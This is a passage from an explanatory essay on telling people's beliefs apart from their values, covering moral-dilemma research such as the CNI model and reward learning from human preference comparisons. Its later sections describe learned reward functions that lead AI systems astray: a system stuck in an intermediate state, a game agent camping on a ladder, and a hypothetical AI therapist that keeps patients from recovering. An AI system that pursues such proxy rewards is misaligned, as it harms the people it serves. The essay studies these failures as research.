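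Advice from a chatbot could prompt the same kind of reflection, and some of it seems good. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 187 people, including scholars and clergy, to compare GPT-4's advice with that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. The participants found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred GPT-4's when they had to choose. But people may call advice useful because they already agree with it. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that people were more willing to act on an AI system's moral verdict when it fitted their existing beliefs.

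Arguments from consistency are harder to classify. Suppose a friend points out that the observer would want a doctor to warn her own brother in the same situation. She may decide that she has been giving confidentiality too much weight when the patient is a stranger. Her beliefs about the treatment are the same as before, so her values have changed, but for a reason she can state and defend.

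## Methods for telling outcome beliefs and values apart

The friend's question about the observer's own brother changed her values but not her beliefs, which we know only because her beliefs are given in the example. A researcher usually has to infer from her verdicts which of the two changed, and the verdicts may not be enough to tell.

Suppose two judges rate the doctor's decision to tell the brother. Both count the treatment as a benefit of 5 and the patient's distress as a harm of 1. The first judge thinks the treatment works nine times in ten and gives confidentiality a weight of 2. The second thinks it works half the time and gives confidentiality no weight at all:

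first judge: 0.9 × 5 − 1 − 2 = +1.5

second judge: 0.5 × 5 − 1 − 0 = +1.5

The two judges give the same rating, so asking them the same question a thousand times would not separate them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of the same data could tell the two explanations apart. Asking the judges to rate a changed case can help. If both learn, and believe, that the treatment is certain to work, the first judge's score rises to 2 and the second's to 4. From the score of 2, the researcher can calculate that the first judge's rule weight is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. Putting that weight into the first judge's earlier rating shows that this judge had put the probability of the treatment working at 0.9.

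The calculation is this easy only because the researcher already knows the benefit and the harm. Otherwise, he has to ask more questions. Raising the probability from 50% to 100% adds 2.5 to either judge's score, so the benefit is worth 5. But however he changes the probability, he can learn only the total of the harm and the rule's weight, which is 3 for the first judge. That could be a harm of 1 and a weight of 2, or a harm of 3 and no rule. To separate these, he could ask her to suppose that the patient has given permission but would be just as distressed. Her score when the benefit is certain would rise from 2 to 4, so the rule's weight is 2.

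Yes-or-no answers contain much less information. Both judges approve in the original case and when the treatment is certain to work, so the researcher can't tell from these answers that they differ. He would have to lower the probability until each judge changed her mind, which happens at 60% for the first and 20% for the second. Even then he learns only the ratio of the combined harm and rule weight to the benefit. A judge who counted all three twice as heavily would switch at the same point. A judge with a rule weight above 4 would never approve, so the researcher couldn't tell a weight of 5 from a weight of 10. The people who opposed paying for kidneys at every level present the same problem.

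### Asking, supposing and simulating

The most direct method is to ask people for probabilities as well as verdicts. It assumes that people can express their expectations as probabilities and that their verdicts rest on those same probabilities. Small errors in the reported probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred values. If the first judge says 70% when her verdict rests on 90%, the researcher gets a rule weight of 0.7 × 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 1, half the true figure. Asking for the probability first makes her less likely to adjust it to defend her verdict, but it may also make her consider odds she would otherwise have ignored.

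The researcher also has to ask about the consequences that matter to the judge, because the effect of an omitted consequence can be mistaken for a moral rule. If the first judge defends confidentiality only because she thinks patients would otherwise stop talking to doctors, and the researcher doesn't ask about that, the calculation still produces a rule weight of 2.

A second method is to ask people to suppose that some fact is true and then judge the act, as Wainryb's interviews and the kidney survey did. People don't need to know their own probabilities for this, but the method assumes that they accept the supposition. If they privately doubt it, the researcher will misjudge the weight of their moral rules, as can happen with the trolley cases. The supposition may also change their other beliefs. If they suppose that a cure is certain to work, they may think the disease can't be very serious,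 and so see less benefit in curing it. The supposed fact should be one that the doctor could have known when he decided, because asking people to suppose that the brother later recovered would invite outcome bias.

Political scientists have tried to estimate what a whole population would think if it knew more, without informing anyone. Scott Althaus did this with surveys that recorded people's opinions, their backgrounds and how much they knew about politics. He fitted a statistical model that predicted opinion from background and knowledge together, then recalculated everyone's predicted opinion as if they had the highest level of knowledge.

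Here is how the method would work with invented figures for a vote on the dam. Half the region's residents are young and half are old:

| | Young residents | Old residents |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are well informed | 20% | 60% |
| Support among the uninformed | 30% | 60% |
| Support among the informed | 50% | 70% |

Actual support is 34% among the young and 66% among the old, or 50% overall. If every resident answered as informed people of the same age do, support would be 60%. Polling only the informed residents would give 65%, because three-quarters of them are old.

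The estimate of 60% is right only if informed and uninformed people of the same age would agree once they knew the same things, and they may not. Someone who reads about dams may do so because she cares about rivers, and her values would then show up in the model as an effect of knowledge. Measuring more of people's backgrounds reduces this problem but can't rule it out. Knowing a lot about politics also differs from knowing what a particular policy will do. Martin Gilens found in 2001 that measures of general political knowledge missed much of the effect of facts about specific policies. Giving randomly chosen people the relevant facts, as in the experiment on the organ shortage, avoids both problems, but it reveals only the effect of the facts the researcher chose. Neither approach identifies which individuals would change their minds.

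### The CNI model

Another approach is to vary the consequences and the moral rule across many scenarios and look for patterns in the answers. The best-known version is the CNI model (consequences, norms, inaction), which Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017).

The model addresses a weakness of the trolley cases. Someone who refuses to push the man may be following a rule against killing, but she may also dislike taking any action in a difficult situation. Someone who pushes him may be counting lives, or may just not care about the rule. Each dilemma in the CNI set therefore comes in four versions. In one set, a hospital director in a developing country has to deal with a foreign student who has caught a contagious virus and has a weak immune system:

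| What the director could do | Moral rule | Acting has |
|---|---|---|
| Give a drug that stops a deadly virus from spreading but kills the student | Forbids acting | Better results |
| Give the same drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps | Forbids acting | Worse results |
| Take the student out of quarantine for life-saving treatment, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps | Requires acting | Better results |
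| Take her out for the same treatment, at the risk of spreading a deadly virus | Requires acting | Worse results |

The model describes an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, then with probability N it follows the rule. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise. The chance of reaching the last step and choosing action is

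r = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

The four equations give the share of people who accept acting in each version. The last column works them out for C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5, which make r equal to 0.28:

| Version | Share who accept acting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule forbids, better results | C + r | 48% |
| Rule forbids, worse results | r | 28% |
| Rule requires, better results | C + (1 − C) × N + r | 72% |
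| Rule requires, worse results | (1 − C) × N + r | 52% |

A researcher calculates the parameters from the percentages. Better results raise acceptance by 20 percentage points, so C is 0.2. Changing the rule from forbidding the act to requiring it raises acceptance by 24 points. This equals (1 − C) × N, so N is 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.3. The remaining 28% then gives I = 0.5.

The method can reverse the conclusion that a researcher would draw from ordinary dilemmas. Many studies have found that people with psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, which seems to suggest that they care more about the greater good. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports the parameters from one of the 2017 studies, with 198 participants. For people low in psychopathy, they were 0.27 for consequences, 0.36 for rules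 and 0.59 for a general preference for inaction. For people high in psychopathy, they were 0.13, 0.00 and 0.53. When the rule forbids an act with better results, these figures imply that 46% of the low group and 54% of the high group would accept the act. The high group accepted more sacrifices because the rule didn't affect their answers at all, even though the consequences also affected them less.

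However, the model separates the effects of consequences from the effects of rules, not beliefs from values. C measures how much people respond to the results the researcher describes. Suppose a woman cares only about results but believes the description in just half of the dilemmas. In the others, she follows the rule because she expects breaking it to end badly. Her answers would give C = 0.5 and N = 1, the highest possible sensitivity to rules, although she values rules only for their results.

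### Do participants read the stories as intended?

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, think misreadings of this kind affect much of the data. They point to "perverse" answers, in which people choose the option that both breaks the rule and leads to worse results. In one of the original studies, these made up 29% of answers when the rule and the results both favoured doing nothing, and 32% when both favoured acting. In the CNI model, such answers reflect a general preference for action or inaction. Baron and Goodwin suspected instead that participants understood the rule or the consequences differently from the researchers.

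The researchers gave 100 people four versions of each of five stories, two of them from the original set. The main questions were what the person should do, which option would have the better outcome, and whether a moral rule favoured either one. For the two original stories, between 26% and 40% of answers were perverse by the researchers' classification, but only 4% to 9% by the participants' own. Participants' comments explained some of the difference. For the story about the student, one participant would have flown in specialists from her home country, and another thought that keeping her away from other people would be enough. Both were rejecting the stipulated outcomes, much as people doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley.

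Participants may also have chosen first and then described the facts to suit their choice, which Baron and Goodwin call "belief overkill". This would make perverse answers disappear almost automatically. They also found signs of carelessness. People who answered quickly gave more perverse answers, and only 37% of answers correctly identified which option was an omission, although that option always began with the words "Do nothing".

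A further objection is that the versions of a dilemma can't be matched as closely as the model requires. To turn a forbidden act into a required one, the researchers often replace harming someone with stopping another person from doing so. In one version of a dilemma, a surgeon can kill a patient for his organs, and in another, the surgeon can stop a colleague from doing it. Most people think the rule against killing is stronger than the rule that we must stop other killers, so the strength of the rule changes along with its direction. The consequences change too, because the colleague may retaliate or may know something that the surgeon doesn't. Baron and Goodwin also argue that a preference for inaction can itself be a moral rule, "first, do no harm", and so should not count as a separate influence.

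In their reply, Gawronski and colleagues accept the point about inaction and admit that their label for N was misleading. But they deny that participants must recognise a rule to follow it. On their account, the model describes how answers change when the story changes, whatever people are thinking. They also argue that using participants' own classifications would be circular, because the thoughts meant to explain the answers would then define them. As evidence that the stories work, they report that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. N was above zero in every study, except among the people high in psychopathy.

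The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The model uses three parameters to describe four percentages, so it makes only one prediction that could easily fail, which is that better results should raise acceptance by the same number of points whether the rule forbids or requires the act. This test can miss a flawed dilemma. In one dilemma, the government can pay a ransom to save a journalist, although the kidnappers will use the money for weapons. The researchers had assumed that a moral rule required payment, but Baron and Goodwin pointed out that many people believe in a rule against giving in to kidnappers. When Gawronski and colleagues checked this for their reply, changing the supposed rule had no effect in six of the eight studies from 2017 and the opposite of the expected effect in the other two. All 23 published studies had used this dilemma, yet the model still fit well overall.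 Gawronski and colleagues now advise researchers to drop it, although doing so did not change whether the result was statistically significant in 23 of their own 24 comparisons between groups.

The estimates also depend on the order of the steps. The model puts consequences before rules, but a model that puts rules first fits any set of answers equally well. With the percentages in the example, the rules-first model gives N = 0.24 and C = 0.26 instead of N = 0.3 and C = 0.2, so the same answers can make either rules or consequences look more important. This happened with real data in one of the 2017 studies, where women's scores were 0.22 for consequences and 0.33 for rules in the original order, but 0.29 for consequences and 0.25 for rules in the reverse order. Comparisons between groups depend much less on the order. Reversing it changed whether a difference was significant in 3 of 24 comparisons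 and never reversed the direction of a significant difference.

In a rejoinder, also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin objected that the checks on individual stories are too weak. A story can pass if most participants read it as intended, but the minority who don't may still produce a difference between groups. If people high in psychopathy interpret ambiguous stories differently, that alone could make them seem insensitive to rules.

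The same doubt applies to the finding that reflection makes people more sensitive to moral rules, which Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) reached using the CNI model in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*. As Kara-Yakoubian describes the three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, some people thought about reasons for their answers to 48 dilemmas while others relied on intuition. Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to moral norms (N) in all three experiments. Thinking about one's intuitions did not, and the time people took didn't consistently explain the result. Sensitivity to consequences rose in only one experiment.

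Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation, because more careful reading should also have raised sensitivity to consequences. But the researchers did not control which reasons participants thought about. Someone who reflects on reporting a violent colleague may decide that the duty to report matters more than she had thought, or may realise that staying silent could encourage him. Either thought could raise N, but only the first would be a change in her values. Asking participants what they expected to happen would help to distinguish the two.

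### Goals and errors

Even perfect data on what someone does in every possible situation would not reveal her values without some assumption about how she makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which represents how she turns goals into actions, including any mistakes she makes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any set of goals, some planner would have led to those same actions.

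Suppose a doctor always warns patients' relatives who are at risk and never warns anyone else. The natural explanation is that he wants to save lives and acts sensibly. He could also want the relatives to die but be so bad at pursuing this goal that he always picks the act that serves it worst. Or he could have no goals and warn people out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, even in untested cases, so no further observation would rule any of them out.

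Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't rule it out just by preferring the simplest explanation. Simplicity gives us no reason to prefer a realistic account of a person, which has to describe both complicated goals and a complicated set of biases. An account on which she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does can be about as short as any account of her behaviour, because each mistake counts as something she wanted. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the length.

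A second rating was enough to tell the two judges apart because the researcher assumed that both calculate their ratings with the approval score, report them honestly and keep the same values from one question to the next. But ratings and stated probabilities are also behaviour, so this problem applies to them too. A judge who says that the treatment works half the time may believe it, or may be giving a figure that makes her verdict look reasonable.

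Despite the theorem, we may still be able to learn what people value if we make assumptions that their behaviour alone doesn't establish. In ordinary life, we assume that people usually know what they want, and that a choice was a mistake if the person regrets it after learning the facts. These assumptions are sensible, and a learning algorithm needs to build in some of them to separate beliefs from values.

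### When values affect beliefs

A common assumption is that people's stated beliefs are independent of their values. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) tested whether thinking about values would change what people said about facts. In January 2020 they surveyed 1,863 Americans about migration, eating animals, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. For each topic they wrote one moral statement and one factual statement about a question that scientists have not settled. On migration, the moral statement was that people should be free to move between countries, and the factual one was that every country benefits economically when workers can do so.

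The main comparison involved 760 of the participants. One group of 375 rated only how likely the factual statements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The other 385 first rated their agreement with the moral statements. Nobody received any new information, and the average and spread of beliefs hardly differed overall (p = 0.09). But left-wing and right-wing participants moved in opposite directions, so the gap between them grew:

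| How participants were divided | Gap with facts only | Gap with values first |
|---|---|---|
| Position on a left–right scale | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Clinton or Trump voter in 2016 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The researchers had predicted a wider gap before collecting the data, but had not specified the calculation they used to measure it. The three measures agree, which is reassuring, particularly because the survey company had recorded party and past votes separately from the experiment. The increase of 0.2 on the left–right measure is still imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.33.

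It is less clear whether people's beliefs really changed. Someone who has just said that people should be free to migrate may give a matching answer about the economy to look consistent, and Barron and colleagues did not pay participants for accurate answers. They also can't rule out that some people said what they thought the researchers wanted. However, participants did not always distort their answers when they had a reason to. Beliefs and values stayed much the same in a group who knew they would be asked to donate to related charities, and participants were no more likely to state more extreme beliefs to persuade another donor. Barron and colleagues suggest that thinking about a value may make people want the facts to support it, or may bring supporting facts to mind, but their experiment could not separate these explanations.

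People can also change which moral rules they appeal to from case to case. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save 100 musicians. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a white man to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra than a Black man to save members of the New York Philharmonic. They appealed to the rule against killing when it protected the Black man and rejected it when it would have protected the white man. Conservatives were more even-handed in that case, but in another study they forgave accidental killings of civilians more readily when American forces had caused them than when Iraqi forces had. A researcher who saw only one of these cases would misjudge how much weight participants gave the rule.

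When people's stated beliefs follow their values, a formula that relies on stated probabilities can get those values wrong. Suppose a judge gives confidentiality a weight of 4 and privately thinks the treatment works 70% of the time. Her score is 0.7 × 5 − 1 − 4 = −1.5, so she disapproves of telling the brother. If she says 30% to make her verdict look better supported, the researcher calculates a weight of 0.3 × 5 − 1 + 1.5 = 2. He therefore thinks her disapproval rests on a factual error he could correct, and expects her to approve once she learns that the treatment works 90% of the time, since her score would then be +1.5. With her actual weight of 4, her score would be −0.5 and she would still disapprove.

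The result is different if a judge's commitment to confidentiality has really made her more pessimistic. Suppose she gives the rule a weight of 2 and would normally put the chance of success at 70%, but thinking about the patient's trust in the doctor lowers her estimate to 50%. Her score falls from +0.5 to −0.5. If she reports her estimate honestly, the formula gives the correct weight of 2, and better information about the treatment could change her verdict. But the rule has affected her verdict both directly and through her estimate, and the second effect is a mistake by her own standards if the evidence supports 70%.

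The same pattern can mislead researchers who study groups. For a second experiment with 100 people, Baron and Goodwin wrote eight cases in which the rule and the results were meant to favour opposite options, a correlation of −1. Participants' judgements of the two had an average correlation of about +0.37, so people tended to think that the option with the better outcome was also the one the rule supported. If verdicts influence beliefs in this way, a statistical analysis will attribute some of the rules' influence to beliefs. This is a reason for caution about the studies of trolley cases and political disagreement in which people's beliefs predicted their verdicts.

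It is hard to say how large the error is likely to be. The extra gap of 0.2 in the experiment by Barron and colleagues is about 5% of the scale. A shift of 5 percentage points in the doctor's case would change the estimated rule weight by 0.25, which is small compared with a weight of 2. But the experiment measured only how much a few minutes of thinking about values widened the gap. Participants in the other group already disagreed along political lines, and years of selective reading and conversation may have produced some of that disagreement.

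Researchers can rely less on stated beliefs by assigning the facts at random, as in the experiment on the organ shortage. In the doctor's case, they would still need to ask the judges afterwards how often the treatment works, preferably without mentioning the doctor's decision. Without that question, they couldn't distinguish a judge who rejects the figure because she dislikes the conclusion it supports from one who believes it but cares more about the rule.

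## Learning a reward function from judges with mistaken beliefs

An algorithm that learns from people's choices usually has no record of what those people believed. When a judge picks the better of two short clips of behaviour, such as a robot crossing a room, the algorithm fits a reward function to her picks using the Bradley–Terry formula. The result depends on what the designers assume she is scoring. If she prefers a clip because of what she expects to happen after it ends, but the algorithm counts only the events in the clip, the learned reward function will include her forecast as if it were part of her goal.

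Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three assumptions. In the formulas, s is the state the system is in, a is the action it takes, r is the reward function, and Σ adds up the steps of the stretch:

| Score | Formula | What the judge weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | The rewards in the stretch |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q∗(sₜ, aₜ) − V∗(sₜ)] | How far each action fell short of the best one available |
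| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | The rewards in the stretch, plus her estimate of what follows its final state, s_T |

V∗(s) is the total reward still to come from a state if the system acts as well as possible from then on, and Q∗(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then acts as well as possible. The advantage, Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The V in the bootstrapped return is the judge's own estimate, which may be wrong.

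The approval score in the doctor's case is a bootstrapped return. The stretch is the day the doctor tells the brother, and it includes the patient's distress (−1) and the broken confidence (−2), which total −3. An observer who thinks the treatment works half the time adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for what she expects to follow, and gets −0.5. An algorithm that assumes the score is a partial return will take −0.5 as her view of telling in itself, when the correct figure is −3.

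### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy's main example is a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Suppose it moves along a row of seven cells, with the treasure in cell 7. The robot loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching the treasure, and can then rest there without losing points. It starts in cell 2. In stretch A it takes one step left, to cell 1, and in stretch B two steps right, to cell 4.

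Cell 1 is a dead end, but the judge believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 to the left would appear in cell 7. She therefore expects a further 10 − 1 = 9 from cell 1. From cell 4 she expects three more steps and the treasure, which makes 7. The scores are:

| Score | A | B | Better stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | A |
| Cumulative advantage, judge thinks the grid wraps around | 0 | −3 | A |
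| Bootstrapped return, judge thinks the grid wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |
| Cumulative advantage, judge knows the grid | −2 | 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, judge knows the grid | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |

Partial return favours A whatever the judge believes, because A is shorter. A model that assumes she scores by partial return predicts that she will pick A 73% of the time. If she actually scores by bootstrapped return and thinks the grid wraps around, she will pick A 95% of the time, and the algorithm will fit the excess by assigning extra reward to moving left.

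Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return predict the same choices between A and B. They differ when a stretch includes a move whose result the judge is wrong about, as when the robot pushes left from cell 1 and stays where it is. A judge who scores by cumulative advantage gives this push an advantage of 0, the highest possible, because she thinks pushing left leads straight to the treasure. An algorithm that models the wall, and assumes she knows about it, infers from her score that pushing against the wall is rewarding in itself, and so trains the robot to stay in cell 1 and push.

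A judge who scores by bootstrapped return adds the reward in the clip to the value of the cell where the robot ends up. The robot takes one step and is still in cell 1, so the clip scores −1 + 9 = 8, one point less than the value of cell 1 alone. The algorithm learns that pushing has a reward of −1, like any other step.

The algorithm can separate her rewards from her forecasts by comparing stretches that end in the same place. From cell 2, the robot can reach cell 1 in one step, or in three steps if it goes right first. The judge's forecast is the same at the end of both stretches, so it cancels out, and the difference of 2 in their scores means that each step has a reward of −1. The algorithm can find the treasure's reward in a similar way, by comparing a stretch in which the robot collects the treasure with one that begins just afterwards. Once it knows the rewards, it can infer from A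 scoring 3 more than B that the judge expects 2 more from cell 1 than from cell 4. It can then discard her forecasts, keep her rewards, and use the true map to send the robot right.

Judges who avoid outcome bias may give feedback that makes their goals harder to recover, unless the algorithm also knows what they believed. Baron and Hershey asked their participants to judge the thinking behind a decision and ignore how it turned out, which is close to scoring by cumulative advantage. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out at a random exit, and one exit is disastrous. A lucky exit raises the bootstrapped return, but the advantage of entering the tunnel is the same wherever the vehicle comes out.

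### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works in general if the judge satisfies two axioms. The algorithm can observe her preferences between short stretches, written ≽∂, but it needs to learn her preferences between whole futures, written ≽. Since chance affects the future, ≽ compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over infinite sequences of states and actions.

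The reward axiom requires that some reward function r expresses ≽. This means that for any two lotteries ℓ and ℓ′,

ℓ ≽ ℓ′ if and only if the limit of v(ℓ) − v(ℓ′), as γ rises to 1, is at least 0

where v(ℓ) is the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 so that the endless sums stay finite. Loosely, the judge prefers the future with the higher expected total reward.

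The alignment axiom connects the two kinds of preference. It requires that the judge has a single picture of how the system will act, π, and a single picture of how the world will respond, P, such that for all stretches h and h′,

h ≽∂ h′ if and only if F(h) ≽ F(h′)

where F(h) is the lottery that begins with h and continues according to π and P. In other words, she prefers the stretch that starts the better imagined future. Her picture can be wrong, but in it, the starting point must have only a temporary effect, so that the share of time spent in each state is the same in the long run wherever the system begins.

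If both axioms hold, the Alignment Theorem says that some pair of functions r and V satisfies

h ≽∂ h′ if and only if Σ r + V(end of h) ≥ Σ r′ + V(end of h′)

where Σ r and Σ r′ are the rewards in h and h′. It also says that in any pair satisfying this condition, r expresses ≽. An algorithm that finds rewards and forecasts that together explain every choice between stretches has therefore found the judge's goal, even if her forecasts are wrong.

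The proof works because the judge's beliefs can change the recovered rewards only by the same amount in every state. The recovered reward for each step may be r(s, a) − r̄, where r̄ is the long-run average reward she expects. Subtracting the same amount from every step of two endless futures doesn't change which is better. The theorem avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's limit on inferring goals from behaviour by assuming how the judge turns goals and beliefs into choices.

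Marklund and Van Roy tried the method on two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per cell, to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. It learned more slowly when the forecasts were large compared with the rewards, and faster when the two stretches being compared ended in the same cell.

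### Where the axioms fail

The alignment axiom implies that a judge's forecast depends only on where a stretch ends, but people also learn from what happens along the way. Suppose the robot reaches cell 1 in three steps instead of one, and the judge decides it is clumsy and lowers her forecast by 3. The two stretches that end in cell 1 now differ by 5 instead of 2, so the algorithm assigns each step a reward of −2.5, which includes the effect of her lower opinion of the robot. Similarly, a judge who sees the robot bump into the wall should stop believing that the grid wraps around. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to judges who revise their beliefs as they watch, but the theorem doesn't cover such judges.

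A milder inconsistency does no harm. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of 1, state 2 gives −1, and a judge counts only the rewards in the clip. She gives a score of 1 to a clip that collects the reward in state 1 and moves to state 2, and prefers it to a clip that has only just arrived in state 1, which she scores 0. No single imagined future can explain this preference, because the second clip is about to collect the same reward and can't end up anywhere worse. Marklund and Van Roy solve the problem by adding a fictitious resting state with no rewards and letting the judge suppose that every clip leads there. The axioms then hold, and the theorem applies to her real choices too.

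Judges who care how results come about are harder to accommodate. The reward function can depend on actions, so it can include a penalty of 2 for breaking a confidence. But it can't distinguish a disclosure with the patient's consent from one without it unless the state records whether the patient agreed. Marklund and Van Roy assume that the judge's rewards depend on an observed state. They call this a strong assumption but think it should be possible to relax it.

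Adding more detail to the state solves only some of these problems. The reward axiom also requires the judge to care about expected totals. In experiments by Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, people especially objected to taking away a bystander's last chance of survival, and a reward function that scores only deaths can't represent that objection. The axiom also ranks futures by their long-run average reward, and one-off gains and losses matter only when the averages are equal. Strict rule-followers would reject this ranking, because under it any permanent improvement, however small, outweighs a single killing unless the state records the killing and the judge's rewards keep penalising it.

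The method also depends on judges really scoring stretches by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy work out whether an algorithm with unlimited data, and correct knowledge of the environment, would find the true goal if it assumed the wrong score:

| How the judge really scores | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes cumulative advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
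|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return assumption does at least as well as the other two in every row of the table. But if people judge decisions by what they wrongly expected, none of the three assumptions lets a learner recover their goals.

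### When means become ends

Designers might hope that confusing forecasts with rewards is mostly harmless. A system that earns rewards for progress towards a goal should, on this view, end up doing the task much as a person would. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that it can instead behave as badly as possible. They say that a learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β when, after any change of scale and starting point,

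r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V∗

so that β = 0 means no mixing and β = 1 means that r̂ is just the value function.

Their example has three states, which we can call waiting, preparation and success. From waiting, the system can try to move on, but each attempt works with only a small probability, ε. From preparation, it can go straight to success or stay where it is. Success always leads back to waiting. Waiting has a reward of 0, preparation −1, and success a large number, M.

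Suppose M is 101 and ε is 1/98. A full round then takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them spent waiting, and earns 101 − 1 = 100. That is 1 per step, the best possible average. Now suppose the algorithm mixes in only 3% of the value:

| State | True reward | Value compared with waiting | Learned reward with 3% mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 98 | 1.97 |
| Success | 101 | 100 | 100.97 |

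Under the learned rewards, a full round earns 102.94 in 100 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in preparation earns 1.97 per step. The system therefore stays in preparation forever and never succeeds. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the lowest average possible in this world.

By the theorem, the same thing happens for any degree of mixing above zero if M is large enough and ε is small enough. But for given values of M and ε, a little mixing can leave the best behaviour unchanged. This holds for mixing below about 2% when M = 101 and ε = 1/98, and below about 13% when M = 20 and ε = 1/15.

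However, a standard algorithm can mix far more than that. Marklund and colleagues consider judges who score by bootstrapped return and an algorithm that assumes they score by partial return. If the judges compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward function is exactly the judges' value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example, the system then stays in preparation whenever M is more than slightly above 1, provided ε is small. Comparing longer stretches produces a blend of reward and value instead. The judges here have correct beliefs about the future, so informing people better would not solve the problem, which arises because the algorithm treats any forecast, true or false, as a goal.

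The result in this example occurs because the system can't reach the rewarding state often but can stay for any length of time in a state that is valuable only as a step towards the reward. Marklund and colleagues point to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In an earlier study, a system trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It could keep collecting the learned reward for being there, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

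They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A system that treats the first step as an end in itself might never ask for more than a minute, because a cured patient would stop coming. In the doctor's case, a system that learned to value telling relatives for its own sake might warn people about untreatable conditions.

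It is unclear how many real tasks have both features. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. A company would also notice a therapist that never made progress, although they argue that the system might fixate on another means after the company fixed that fault. The risk seems greatest in long tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats each answer as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between the scores.

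### Earlier attempts

Before this work, researchers mostly tried to separate beliefs from goals in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her actions rather than her choices between clips. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man who buys a tin of anchovies, who may like anchovies or may think the tin contains tuna. De Font-Reaulx also warns that such methods can mistake a means for an end, for example by concluding that a woman who gets a flu vaccine finds being vaccinated rewarding. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) introduced a program that considered preferences, false beliefs and weakness of will together. When someone took a long way round to a vegetarian café, the program considered both that she might be avoiding a tempting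 doughnut shop and that she might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred people's mistaken beliefs about how a system's controls worked by watching them pursue known goals. They then used those beliefs to infer what people wanted in new tasks, and used the method to help 12 people play a spacecraft-landing game. A single known goal is not enough to identify a person's beliefs, because any behavior would fit the belief that every action leads to that goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several goals, or assumed that people's beliefs were fairly close to the truth. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that learning from choices between clips may require weaker assumptions, because the clips show outcomes and the judge can react to whether they are what she wanted.

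### Tests on people

The evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip is fairly good. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that regret, the negative of cumulative advantage, predicted people's choices better than partial return and led to better reward functions. But according to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the tests used deterministic worlds, where regret gives the same result as the change in total expected reward over the clip. If two clips start in the same place and the judge's forecasts are correct, this change differs from the bootstrapped return only by an amount that cancels out when the clips are compared. So we can't tell from these tests whether people were judging decisions or results, which is what matters when their beliefs are false.

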